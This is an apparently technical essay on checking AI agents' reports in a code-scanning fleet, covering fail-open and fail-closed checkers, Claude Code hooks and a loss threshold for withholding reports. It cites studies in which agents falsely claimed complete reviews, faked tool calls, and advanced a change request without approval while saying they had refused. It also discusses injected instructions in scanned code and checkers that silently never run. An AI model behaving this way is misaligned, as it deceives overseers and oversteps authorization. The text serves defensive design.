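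An honest status does not show how good the findings are. Agents that honestly reported that their review was partial missed 76.8% of the planted defects, more than any other group. The orchestrator should therefore never conclude from a partial report with no findings that a repository is clean.

### When an orchestrator repeats what it was told

An orchestrator that summarizes its subordinate agents' reports makes claims about work it did not do. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 warns that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Together, these tendencies could turn a subordinate agent's guess into a firm statement in the weekly overview.

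Smyth and colleagues tested delegation directly. In 1,200 additional runs, six models did the same reviews, half of them with subordinate agents and half without.

| | Delegation prohibited | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 600 | 600 |
| Runs that missed at least one file | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among these | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all runs | 46% | 31% |

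Delegation made the reviews more thorough and reduced the number of misleading reports from about 276 to 183. But when a gap remained, the final report was less likely to disclose it. The researchers did not establish why. Perhaps a subordinate agent failed to mention the files it had skipped, or the orchestrator left this out of its summary. In the fleet, a checker between the subordinate agents and the orchestrator could catch only the first kind of omission. To catch the second, the company would also need to check what the orchestrator sends to humans.

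Newer models may be more reliable. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than the company's previous models to falsely claim that it has completed a task. This result comes from Anthropic's own automated audit, and the previous models often made such claims. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports in the main experiment by Smyth and colleagues, but it still gave misleading reports for 59% of its incomplete reviews.

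### Required fields and invented values

Designers often argue that a required field makes an agent supply information it would otherwise leave out. This is plausible when the agent has the information. An agent that scanned 397 files but would not otherwise have mentioned the number will probably enter it if the format has a field for it.

An agent that lacks information the report requires may invent it. For example, an agent that failed to download a repository might invent a commit. If the vendor's software enforces the schema during generation, the model has to write digits for files_scanned, whether or not it kept count.

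The experiment by Smyth and colleagues offers indirect evidence. The prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped their reviews, but most agents with incomplete reviews either gave a false account or did not mention the gap, so asking for information is not enough to obtain it. The experiment cannot show whether asking caused any of the false claims, because it had no comparison group without the request. A request in a prompt is also weaker than a required field, which the other two studies did not test either. A direct test would give agents the same task with either a required field, an optional field or a field that accepts "unknown", and then compare their answers with the logs.

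Required fields have another advantage that the objection does not affect. In the 213 runs where agents did not mention a gap, a program would have had no claim to check. A required count would have forced each of these agents either to disclose the gap or to state a false number. Some would presumably have given a false number, but a checker can compare that number with a log.

The company can keep this advantage and reduce the pressure to invent by allowing an explicit null, just as it could for the commit of a failed scan:

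```json
"files_scanned": {
  "type": ["integer", "null"],
  "minimum": 0,
  "maximum": 1000000
}
```

The field remains required, so an agent cannot omit it. The checker should reject null when the status is "complete", because an agent that doesn't know how many files it scanned cannot know that it scanned them all. Developers also have to change the rule that compares the two counts. In Python, checking whether null is greater than 412 raises an error, so the old rule would crash on an honest report. Agents may also enter null to save effort, so the company should track how often they use it and investigate if the share rises.

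A better solution for counts is to have the software around the agent count the files in the scanner's log and enter the number itself, so the agent can't invent it. The company may still want the agent to state its own number in a separate field, because a large difference between the two would be a reason to distrust the rest of the report.

Logs, too, are unreliable if the agent can change them. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A log can also record an action that had no effect. In one test by Wang and colleagues, an agent reported that it had applied a change exactly once, and the effect log contained a completed entry, but the change had never reached the local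 files. Similarly, the scanning fleet's log could contain an entry for a file that the scanner opened but failed to parse, so the log should record the result of each scan as well as its start.

### Checking a report against the full record

Logs can supply counts, but most of the false claims that Yang and colleagues collected were not about counts. Detecting the others requires comparing the text of the report with the record of the work. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this with the language model GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the claims in a report, compares each with the earlier conversation and tool records, and gives its evidence. They tested it against the same model given only a short request to find unfaithful claims, using 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

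| | Detector | Short request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |

The detector missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and about one alarm in eleven was false. In one false alarm, it flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. The researchers recommend using the detector to support human reviewers instead of replacing them.

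For the fleet, such a detector would be a second, probabilistic checker, and it would need the complete record of each scan, which is often long. It may be sensible to run it only on reports with serious consequences, such as those that declare an important repository clean.

### Hostile text in valid fields

An outsider can also cause a false report. The code and documentation that the scanning agents read may contain hidden instructions, as may the outside statements in the ledger template. If an agent copies these instructions into its summary, the report still passes structural validation. The schema limits the summary to 2,000 characters, but it cannot be used to check whether the text describes the scan or instructs the orchestrator.

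Stricter limits on what each field accepts would narrow this route. The status field can hold only three values, so it cannot carry a sentence. The library field accepts any text of up to 200 characters, which is more than most names need and enough for an instruction. Allowing only the characters found in real package names would make an instruction harder to insert, and checking the value against a list of known packages would make it harder still. The company could also show the summary only to people, not to the orchestrator.

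Even with these limits, an attacker who controls what an agent writes can do damage without a free-text field. The agent can enter "complete" and an empty findings list, both of which the schema allows, and the orchestrator will mark a vulnerable repository as clean.

The company also can't count on the orchestrator to notice a bad report. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested 16 combinations of models and agent software on tasks in which one of four subordinate agents had a harmful or careless goal. When another subordinate agent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response 72.0% of the time on average. The scenarios were deliberately dangerous and did not involve a structural checker, but they show that a correct report from one agent may not be enough to stop the orchestrator from acting on a bad report from another.

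### What readers take "validated" to mean

Suppose the fleet's checker adds the word "validated" to every report it accepts. The developers who wrote the checker know the word refers to the format, but a security team member who sees it above an empty findings list may conclude that someone has confirmed the repository is safe.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe a more general version of this confusion. They distinguish a coordination contract, which establishes that an agent followed the agreed procedure, from a verification contract, which establishes that the output is correct. In their example of a coordination contract, a program treats a task as finished when the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open and the agent has confirmed the result twice. The program does not run any tests or look at the code. In a second example,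 a program searches a report for the text "tests: pass" and accepts it as proof that the tests passed, although the text shows only that the agent wrote those words.

They argue that such signals gradually replace human judgment as the volume of work grows. They compare G, the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, with H, the number that a person can properly examine in that time. A security team member who needs five minutes to compare a scan report with the code can examine 96 reports in an eight-hour day. The fleet produces 2,000, so G is about 21 times H. Someone who must still approve every report will have to rely on the label.

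Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that adding automated checks makes the problem worse, because reviewers turn to signals that are easy to check and become less familiar with the code itself. They offer a conceptual argument without measurements and maintain that it needs none. The claim about volume is hard to dispute because it is mostly arithmetic, but the claim about automation depends on how people behave. A checker that opens the cited line of code next to each finding might shorten the review from five minutes to two. That would raise H to 240, which is an improvement but still far too few for 2,000 reports. A green label without evidence could well have the opposite effect.

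There is related evidence on labels, though it concerns models rather than people. When Mao and colleagues swapped the labels that showed whether a subordinate agent belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained the risky response nearly three times as often. Hiding such labels was the most consistent of the three defenses they tried. A "validated" label describes a report rather than its author, so its effect may differ. If the orchestrator receives only reports that passed the check, the label adds no information, and the company can leave it out.

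Yang and colleagues collected a real case of this kind of misreading. An agent ran Biome, a program that checks the format of code, kept only the output line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and reported "All clean". But Biome can print the same line when it has found errors, and a later check did find one. Wang and colleagues describe a delivered agent that passed every automatic validity check while leaving four of its five required output categories empty, so a label based on those checks would have been accurate but of little use to the customer.

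A better label would list the tests and their results. For the report with the wrong file count, it could read: "Format valid. Log shows 397 of 412 files. Findings not checked." Yang and colleagues similarly recommend that reports state the conditions of each test and what remains unverified, but they have not tested whether this changes readers' decisions. Readers who see the same three sentences 2,000 times a day may stop reading them. The company could reduce this risk by showing the full label only when the log and the report disagree, or when a person is about to act on the findings.

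## A rejected report and a broken checker

Some engineers use "fail-closed" to mean withholding every report that the checker rejects. Others use it to mean withholding reports when the checker itself breaks down. The two policies are easy to confuse because "fail" can describe either the report or the checker. A company has to decide the two cases separately, because a rejection is evidence that something is wrong with the report, whereas a checker crash may have nothing to do with the report.

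### Door locks and the two decisions

Suppose an office door has an electric lock and a badge reader. If a visitor holds up an unknown badge, the door stays locked, whether the lock is fail-secure or fail-safe. The type of lock matters only when the power goes out and the reader cannot check badges. A fail-secure lock then stays locked because it needs current to open, while a fail-safe lock opens because it needs current to stay locked. A builder might choose a fail-secure lock for a server room and a fail-safe lock for a door on an escape route.

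In software, fail-closed corresponds to the fail-secure lock and fail-open to the fail-safe lock. If the checker reaches no verdict on a scan report, a fail-closed system withholds the report and a fail-open system delivers it unchecked. The two terms apply only to the last row of this table:

| Verdict | Report delivered | Report withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Normal operation | A fault in the delivery |
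| Reject | The checker only advises | The checker blocks |
| **No verdict** | **Fail-open** | **Fail-closed** |

A company can combine the choices in the last two rows in any way. A checker that blocks every rejected report can still be fail-open, just as a badge reader on an escape route refuses unknown badges while it has power but unlocks the door when the power fails. A team trying out a new checker might deliver rejected reports with a warning. Making that system fail-closed would be odd, because the orchestrator would receive reports with known faults but not unchecked ones.

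When the checker rejects a report, someone has to correct the report or repeat the scan. If the checker itself fails, the company should repair it and run it again on the stored report, because a new scan would use model time and produce another report that the broken checker cannot validate.

### A third state besides accept and reject

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines fail-closed and fail-open for agent actions. If the enforcement software itself breaks, for instance because of a malformed contract, an error in the evaluating code or an unreachable rule store, a fail-closed policy denies the action and a fail-open policy permits it. The paper adds a third state, "unevaluated", for actions on which the software reached no verdict. These actions count as neither compliant nor violations, and every verdict in the software has a separate field for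 whether an evaluation took place.

Reports need the same separation. "Delivered" and "withheld" describe what the system did with a report, while "unevaluated" describes what the company knows about it. An engineer who finds only "blocked" in a log cannot tell whether the fault is in the report or in the checker.

Claude Code makes this distinction in its auto mode, where a classifier model reviews tool calls before they run. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the recorded reason for a denial usually names the rule the classifier applied, such as "[Data Exfiltration]". Claude Code also blocks a call if it cannot parse the classifier's response, but the reason then begins with "Auto mode could not evaluate this action". If the classifier model is down, the reason is "Classifier unavailable".

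In the fleet's checker, the difficulty is that a bad report and a bug can both raise an error in the program. Malformed JSON makes the parser raise an error, yet it is a fault of the report and deserves a rejection. An error anywhere else in the checker is probably a bug. The following function treats them differently. It uses the duplicate-key and count functions from the earlier examples, and schema_error stands for a function that returns the first violation of the schema:

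```python
def evaluate(text):
    try:
        try:
            report = json.loads(text, object_pairs_hook=refuse_duplicates)
        except ValueError as fault:
            return "reject", str(fault)
        fault = schema_error(report) or count_error(report)
        if fault:
            return "reject", fault
        return "accept", None
    except Exception as problem:
        return "unevaluated", repr(problem)
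```

If the developers allow null for files_scanned but forget to update the count rule, a report that correctly gives null crashes the rule, and the function returns "unevaluated". If the function's last line returned "reject" instead, the system might ask the agent for a corrected report. The agent could then replace the null with an invented number, and the second report would pass.

The checker returns nothing if it hangs or the operating system kills it. The calling program should therefore record each report as unevaluated before the check begins and overwrite that entry only when it receives a verdict.

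### How missing verdicts inflate a pass rate

Suppose the checker normally accepts 94% of the fleet's reports. One day it is down for six hours, and 500 of that day's 2,000 reports go unchecked. It accepts 1,410 of the other 1,500 and rejects 90. The company's dashboard shows the share of reports that passed, and someone has to decide what to do with the 500.

If the dashboard counts them as passes, it shows 1,910 out of 2,000, or 95.5%, so the outage seems to have improved the fleet. In general, if the checker accepts a share a of the reports it evaluates, and a share u of all reports is unevaluated, the dashboard shows

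a(1 − u) + u = a + u(1 − a)

This figure rises with every additional hour of downtime. The table assumes that reports arrive evenly over 24 hours.

| Outage | Unevaluated reports | Counted as passes | Counted as rejections | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 6 hours | 500 | 95.5% | 70.5% | 94.0% |
| 12 hours | 1,000 | 97.0% | 47.0% | 94.0% |
| 24 hours | 2,000 | 100.0% | 0.0% | no figure |

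If a dashboard counts missing verdicts as passes, the pass rate is highest when the checker doesn't run at all. Counting them as rejections lowers the agents' pass rate because of a fault in the checker. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave unevaluated actions out of the calculation, which gives the right answer if the missing cases resemble the others. That is plausible after a power cut, but less so if the reports themselves cause the crashes. If the checker ran out of memory on very long reports, and those contained more errors than short ones, the 94% would describe only the easier part of the work.

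The company can't know what the checker would have decided about the 500 reports, but it can calculate the range of possible pass rates, from 70.5% if the checker had rejected them all to 95.5% if it had passed them all. With only 20 unevaluated reports, the range would shrink to between 93.1% and 94.1%, so it makes sense to show the number of unevaluated reports next to the pass rate.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) reports limits of this kind for a related problem. Khurdi ran agents repeatedly in simulated business software and compared the database before and after each run to find unauthorized changes. Some runs ended in an error before any damage occurred. Khurdi counts these as harmless in the main figure and as harmful in a separate upper bound. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 0 of 16 runs by the main figure and 5 of 16 by the upper bound. Without the upper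 bound, readers would not know that five of the runs had ended in an error.

### Blocking before an action and after it

Bhardwaj and colleagues also distinguish between blocking an agent before it acts and after. Pre-action denial prevents the action, while post-action denial lets it happen and withholds the result, which is why they call the latter "a redaction mechanism". Only pre-action denial can enforce a limit on an irreversible operation.

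A developer can't always choose between them. Software that receives only the results of tool calls cannot stop a call, because the tool has already run. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore publish a table of the places where their library cannot block an action before it happens. They worry that users will misread the phrase "enforcement enabled" in products that can only withhold results.

A check on a subordinate agent's report always comes after that agent's work. In the earlier example, the billing agent gave a customer a 40% discount when the contract allowed 10%. If the checker compares the report with the contract and the system withholds the report, the customer has still received the discount, and the person who could correct the invoice doesn't learn about it. To enforce the limit, the company has to check the agent's request before the billing system carries it out.

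In one of Khurdi's tasks, the agent was asked to reopen an incident and advance a change request. The request needed approval from a change advisory board, and none was on record, so the agent should have reopened the incident and refused to advance the request. Agents from one model family advanced it while declaring that they had refused. A structural checker would have accepted that declaration if it had the right form. A checker that compared it with the database might have rejected it, but the agent would already have bypassed the board. Khurdi points out that resetting the database entry does not supply the missing authorization.

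The scanning agents only read code, so there is nothing to undo. Withholding one of their reports doesn't recover the computing time the scan used, and it leaves the orchestrator with less information. It can only affect what happens next, for example by preventing the orchestrator from marking a repository as clean because of that report. Whether this protection is worth the lost information depends on what the orchestrator would have done with the report.

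### What Claude Code does when a hook fails

Developers can add a checker to Claude Code as a hook, usually a command or web request that Claude Code runs at a set point, such as before a tool call. A command passes on its result mainly through its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. An exit code of 0 lets the action continue, and 2 blocks it on events where blocking is possible. According to Anthropic's documentation, any other code normally counts as an error in the hook, and on most events the action then goes ahead.

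The action also goes ahead if the hook cannot start, prints invalid JSON or takes too long, so Claude Code's hooks are fail-open by default. Even exit code 1, which Unix programs usually return when something goes wrong, doesn't block the action unless the hook also prints a valid decision to block. A checker written in Python returns 1 when it crashes, so the crash lets the action through. A command that hangs delays the action until the time limit, which is ten minutes by default on most events. A structural check should take less than a second, so the fleet could use a much shorter limit.

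Exit codes are a fragile way to separate a verdict from a failure, because other programs use the same numbers for their own purposes. If a hook that runs before a tool call points to a missing JavaScript file, Node returns 1 and the tool call proceeds. If the missing file is a Python script, Python returns 2, which Claude Code treats as a decision to block. Whether the missing checker fails open or fails closed is then an accident of the language it was supposed to be written in.

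The same hook can also behave differently on different computers. On Windows machines without Git Bash, a program for running Unix-style commands, some failed hooks block the tool call by default. Installing Git for Windows, which includes Git Bash, can make such a hook fail-open without any change to its configuration.

Since version 2.1.295, developers can set the onFailure option to "block" for commands and web requests. Anthropic suggests testing this with a hook that checks every shell command. If the checking script is missing, Claude Code refuses even the harmless command ls, which lists files, whereas without the option ls runs. The error message states that the hook failed and that the option caused the block, so developers should be able to tell that the hook didn't reject ls itself.

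For reports, the obvious event is SubagentStop, which occurs when a subordinate agent finishes. Here, exit code 2 instead prevents the agent from stopping and gives it the hook's error message as its next instruction. An agent that left out the commit can then add the missing field, but it cannot repair a checker that has crashed. Anthropic gives this as the reason onFailure has no effect on SubagentStop. A developer who sets every hook to "block" therefore gets a fail-closed check before tool calls and a fail-open check on reports.

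Claude Code also has a safeguard for the missing Python script. If a SubagentStop hook returns 2, prints no output and gives an error message about a missing file, Claude Code treats the hook as failed and lets the agent stop. However, Python's standard module for command-line options also returns 2 when someone misspells an option. The agent would then receive the checker's usage message and might start changing a report that had nothing wrong with it. Claude Code normally ends such a loop after eight blocks in a row, but the count restarts whenever the agent calls a tool.

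Since version 2.1.271, some subordinate agents deliver their report through a tool called SubagentHandback before they stop. For these agents, the last message that a SubagentStop hook receives contains at most closing remarks, so a checker in that hook would examine the wrong text after the report had already gone out. Developers can instead run the checker before the SubagentHandback call, where it receives the report as the tool's input. They can also run it after the Agent tool, which the orchestrator uses to start subordinate agents, but a block at that point only adds an error message for the orchestrator.

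| When the hook runs | Exit code 2 | Hook fails, default setting | Hook fails, onFailure is "block" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SubagentHandback | Report is not delivered | Report is delivered | Report is not delivered |
| At SubagentStop | Agent has to continue | Agent stops normally | Agent stops normally |
| After the Agent tool | Orchestrator gets an error message as well as the result | Orchestrator gets the result | Orchestrator gets an error message as well as the result |

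The hook before SubagentHandback is the only one of these three places that can make report delivery fail-closed. The agent still can't repair the checker there, and it may try to deliver the same report repeatedly. A company that uses this hook should make sure a failure of the hook alerts a person.

### The same decision in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, has a setting for this decision called failurePolicy. Before Kubernetes saves a requested change, such as the start of a new program, it can send the request to an outside checker called an admission webhook. If the webhook refuses the request, Kubernetes rejects it. The failurePolicy setting applies when the webhook returns an error or doesn't respond in time (ten seconds by default). If it is set to "Fail", Kubernetes rejects the request, and if it is set to "Ignore", Kubernetes continues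 as if it had not called that webhook.

The setting does not affect a real refusal, so Kubernetes keeps the two decisions separate. The name "Fail" may still confuse people, because it means the request fails whenever the webhook fails. "Fail" is the default in the current version of the interface, whereas Claude Code lets the action continue on most events when a hook fails.

An admission webhook checks a request before Kubernetes acts on it. If Kubernetes rejects the request, the running system stays as it was, and the requester gets an error and can try again later. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* likewise recommends that developers of cybersecurity agents check each sensitive tool call before it runs and "fail closed if review times out or becomes unavailable". These examples don't settle what to do with a finished report, because withholding it does not prevent the work it describes.

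### When nobody notices that the checker is missing

A failure policy applies only when some program tries to call the checker and notices that the call failed. If the configuration never leads to a call, there is no failure, and a system with a fail-closed setting will deliver every report unchecked. The financial-services template has this weakness if a firm's software never runs validate.py. In Claude Code, several plausible settings have the same result:

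| Configuration | Why the checker doesn't run |
|---|---|
| A hook for agents named "scanner", when the scanner comes from a plugin | The agent's full name includes the plugin, as in "fleet-tools:scanner", and the short name doesn't match it |
| A SubagentStop hook with an "if" condition | Claude Code evaluates these conditions only for tool events, and on other events it never runs a hook that has one |
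| A hook in the file that defines a project's subordinate agent | The hook runs only after someone has accepted a trust dialog for the folder, and a non-interactive run doesn't count as acceptance |

The last case could easily affect a fleet of agents. A developer tests the agent on a laptop, accepts the dialog and sees the checker reject a bad report. The company then runs 200 copies non-interactively on servers where nobody has opened the dialog, and none of the copies has a checker.

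Similarly, some older versions of Anthropic's Agent SDK silently ignored invalid schemas. In newer versions, a developer can still overlook a failure, because the result may have the subtype "success" and contain structured data even if the last model request ended in an API error or a refusal. Anthropic tells developers not to use that data if the result's is_error field is true.

Khurdi looked for such gaps in his own test software. Each task has verifiers, which check the final state of the database, and each verifier includes the name of its server. If someone mistyped that name, the software would silently drop the verifier, and a run that should have failed could pass. None of the 76 verifiers had a wrong name, but Khurdi added a test that stops the program if one ever does. He also found that if the list of tools failed to load, an agent would run without any tools, and the software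 would record this infrastructure fault as the agent stalling without doing damage.

Sometimes a checker runs but looks for a field in the wrong place. Bhardwaj and colleagues had a rule about a field called output.pii_detected, which indicates whether an output contains personal data. In an earlier version of their software, one part stored the field under this full name, and another stored it as "pii_detected" inside an object called "output". The rule worked when the software enforced the contract. When the software measured compliance, it didn't find the field and silently treated the condition as false, so the same contract produced two different compliance rates. If a rule cannot find its field, the checker should reject the report if the agent was supposed to supply the field, and return "unevaluated" otherwise.

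A checker may also cover only some of the routes a report can take. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, developers can attach checks called guardrails to agents and tools. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output. Suppose one agent receives a request from the security team, a second scans the repository and a third writes the answer. Neither kind of guardrail examines the second agent's report, even if a developer has attached both to that agent. Tool guardrails run only on the function tools developers attach them to. OpenAI therefore recommends placing validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

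A more reliable design works like a fail-secure door lock, which opens only when it receives current and so stays locked if someone cuts the wire or forgets to install the badge reader. The company can likewise have the orchestrator read reports only from a folder that only the checker can write to. If the checker is missing, no reports arrive, and the orchestrator soon notices that they are overdue. A company that prefers to fail open can add a second program that moves a report into the folder after five minutes without a verdict and records it as unevaluated.

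The company can also compare its records at the end of each day. Each of the 2,000 tasks should have an accepted, rejected or unevaluated report, or an entry stating that no report arrived. If the orchestrator used 2,000 reports but the checker's records account for only 1,700, 300 reports took a route without a checker. Sending a deliberately faulty test report along each route would reveal the same gap sooner. The test has to run on the fleet's servers, because a checker that works on a developer's laptop may not have started on those servers.

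## When withholding a report is worth its cost

A company that can tell a rejected report from an unevaluated one must still decide what to do with each. Many engineers start from a rule of thumb in computer security, which is to refuse whatever the system cannot verify. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a study of programs that decide whether an agent has completed its work, recommends this default because a question the program cannot answer might otherwise count as a pass. The rule goes back to a 1975 argument about access to stored information, and that argument fits some reports much better than others.

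### The case for fail-closed

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder proposed eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of these, "fail-safe defaults", is that a system should deny access unless a rule explicitly permits it. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, observes that security specialists often call this "deny by default", although the original wording also applies to safety and control systems.

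For a checker, the principle means that a report reaches its reader only after an explicit "accept", so a crash leaves the report withheld. The argument has four premises:

- Someone soon notices a mistaken refusal and repairs it.
- A mistaken permission may go unnoticed, because everything seems to work normally.
- Refusal leaves the system in a safe state in the meantime.
- Designers of a large system will overlook some cases, and the default decides what happens in them.

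Designers certainly overlook cases, such as the null file count that crashes an outdated count rule.

There is also good evidence that when a check wrongly lets a bad report through, the reader will often not notice anything unusual. *CURA* (2026) examined 71 failed runs by agents that operate a computer, and 64 ended with the agent claiming to have completed the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested agents on simulated airline bookings. In 78% of the observed failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had raised an error.

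A mistaken refusal is easier to notice when someone is waiting for the result. An employee who can't open a file will complain, and the fleet's orchestrator, which assigned every scan, can see which task_id has no report. But if a scanning agent finds a password in the code and sends an extra message about it, nobody will notice if the checker withholds that message, because nobody asked for it.

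GitLab, which hosts software projects, had this problem with its backups. According to Vivian Voss, its backup script sent an email whenever a backup failed. After a change elsewhere in the company's email system, the receiving end silently rejected these emails for months, so failed backups looked the same as successful ones. On January 31, 2017, someone accidentally deleted data from the main database. In its postmortem, GitLab estimated that the loss affected about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. If the script had also sent a message after every successful backup, a missing message might have alerted someone much earlier.

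The people who write a checker may not notice its mistaken refusals either. *Bounded Loops* reports that they document how their checks are too permissive but overlook how the checks are too strict. It recommends testing a check against defects that its author did not write. To find mistaken refusals, the company would also have to test the check with unusual but sound reports.

The idea that refusal is safe has drawn the most direct criticism. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, argues that Saltzer and Schroeder tacitly assumed that people use a system to obtain information. A refusal then seems harmless, because the user still has the information they had before. This reasoning can fail when software controls physical things. In Lappeenranta, Finland, an attack cut off a heating system's internet connection. The controllers kept rebooting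 without restoring it and eventually shut down the heating.

This objection applies to reports too, even though they are only information. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a blocked message between programs leaves no physical residue, unlike an object dropped by a robot. But withholding a report can still cause harm, because its reader acts on what they know. If a report about a dangerous library never arrives, the company keeps using the library.

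Failing closed can also be justified when refusal does some harm, as long as the alternative is much more harmful. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that looks for confidential data in developers' prompts to coding agents. It blocks a prompt if its classifier takes more than ten seconds, returns an unreadable answer or cannot be reached. A leak is irreversible, whereas a mistaken block only inconveniences the developer. This is a convincing reason for that filter to fail closed, but the company has to ask whether delivering a bad report would also do much more harm than withholding a good one.

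### The case for fail-open

Most reports are sound. If 2% of the fleet's reports are bad and the checker crashes for reasons unrelated to report quality, a fail-closed system withholds an average of 49 sound reports for every bad one.

Checkers have bugs too. Reddy and colleagues built checks that examine an agent's tool calls before they run. If a check itself raises an error, their software logs the error and lets the call proceed, because they did not want faulty checks to block valid calls.

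Withholding a report may also withhold a warning. If a scan report never reaches the orchestrator, no one can learn from it that a library is vulnerable, even if the report is accurate.

A mistake that gets through when the system fails open can still be exposed later. If the repaired checker rejects the stored report, the orchestrator can withdraw the repository's "clean" mark. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which discusses protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, states that a failure of the protection system should not silently preserve permission for an operation that needs the protection, but that not every fault has to force the whole facility into one safe state. Delivering a report with a visible "unevaluated" mark seems compatible with this if the report only updates a list, but not if it starts an irreversible operation.

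One objection to fail-open systems is that they give people little reason to repair the checker. Missing reports prompt someone to investigate, but a broken checker can stay broken for weeks if reports keep arriving. A company that uses a fail-open system therefore needs to alert someone whenever the number of unevaluated reports rises.

Some experimental evidence compares the two defaults, but for agents' actions rather than their reports. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) deliberately caused faults while agents used tools. The fail-open configuration let through all 100 unauthorized effects measured, and the fail-closed configurations let through none. One fail-closed configuration also had throughput at least as high as the fail-open one. These results show how much protection a fail-open system loses when an action is bad. The choice for a fleet also depends heavily on how often actions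 or reports are bad, which these results do not show.

Massacci mentions a US government catalogue of security measures that tells organizations to select an appropriate failure mode, such as fail-open or fail-closed, but doesn't explain how to choose one. A small calculation can help with that choice.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a report is bad, given everything the company knows about it. Let L be the loss if the orchestrator receives a bad report, and D the loss if the system withholds a sound one. Assume for now that delivering a sound report and withholding a bad one cause no loss.

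If the system delivers the report, the average loss is pL. If it withholds the report, the average loss is (1 − p)D. Withholding is better when

pL > (1 − p)D

Adding pD to both sides gives p(D + L) > D, so the system should withhold the report when

p > D / (D + L)

*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) derives the same threshold for deciding whether to treat a patient and calls it a standard result. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) applies it to filters that screen documents before a language model reads them. It writes the threshold as 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false block. The two forms agree because the threshold depends only on the ratio L/D. The company therefore doesn't need to express either loss in dollars if it can say how many times worse one is than the other.

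Assuming that withholding a bad report causes no loss is a simplification. The assumption nearly holds for the check described in *CURA*, which refuses some tasks before the agent starts. Its 20 correct refusals together cost less than one average task. A report checker acts after the agent has done the work, so somebody has to repeat the scan. If repeating it adds a loss of r, the threshold becomes D/(D + L − r). With D = 1, L = 20 and r = 1, the threshold rises only from 4.8% to 5.0%.

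*Act or Escalate?* (2026) similarly assumes that passing a decision to a human costs the same whether or not the model was right. Under that assumption, the model should escalate when its probability of error exceeds the cost of escalation divided by the cost of a wrong action. This threshold is 1/20 in this example.

Blocking a report can also change later costs. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) derives a rule for agents that take many steps in a row, with an extra term for this change. If agents in the fleet often respond to a rejection by inventing a value that passes, the company should be more reluctant to block than it would be under the simple threshold.

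### No verdict

Suppose the checker crashes for a reason unrelated to the report. The company then has no information specific to that report, so p is the fleet's base rate of 2%.

The loss from withholding a sound report is the unit here, so D = 1. For an internal tool that few people use, delivering a bad report might be 20 times as harmful as withholding a sound one. Withholding is then better only if the chance that the report is bad exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%. That chance is 2%, so the system should deliver the report. The average loss is 0.40 with delivery and 0.98 without.

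For the code that handles customers' payments, a bad report might be 100 times as harmful as a delay. The threshold then falls to 1/101, or 1.0%, and the system should withhold the report because delivering it would now cause an average harm of 2.00, while withholding it would still cause 0.98.

Withholding a report is the better choice only when L, the harm of a bad report relative to the harm of a delay, is above 49. A team unsure whether L is 20 or 30 doesn't need to settle the question, because both values favor delivery.

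### A rejection

A rejection raises p because the checker has found something. Suppose it catches 90% of bad reports and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. For a day's 2,000 reports, the numbers are:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reports | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Sound reports | 98 | 1,862 | 1,960 |
| Total | 134 | 1,866 | 2,000 |

At L = 20, withholding all 134 rejected reports is better than delivering them, even though only 36 are bad. Those 36 make up about 27% of the rejections, far above the 4.8% threshold. Delivering all 134 would cause 36 × 20 = 720 units of harm, whereas withholding them causes 98, one for each good report delayed. Withholding remains the better choice as long as a bad report is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as a delay.

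A structural checker may catch far fewer than 90% of bad reports, since a misread version number still has the right form. If it caught 30%, or 12 of the 40, about 11% of its rejections would be correct, which is still enough to justify blocking at L = 20. Blocking stops being justified when the checker catches fewer than about one bad report in eight. Reddy and colleagues found that one of their checks was right in only 5% of its rejections, which would barely justify blocking.

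The same company can therefore reasonably block rejected reports and deliver unevaluated ones. A rejection raises the probability that a report is bad from 2% to 27%, while a crash unrelated to the report leaves it at 2%.

If a working checker blocks the reports it rejects and delivers the rest, the loss on 2,000 reports at L = 20 is 178, with 98 from false rejections and 80 from the four bad reports that pass. Without a checker, the loss is 800 if the system delivers every report and 1,960 if it withholds them all, so even the better default loses more than four times as much as a working checker. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* distinguishes fail-safe behavior from fault tolerance, in which spare or independent components keep the protection running after one of them fails. Running a second copy of the checker on another machine, or retrying after a minute, could resolve many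 failures before the system has to use the default, though a second copy will not help if a bug makes both copies crash on the same report.

### Reports that raise an alarm

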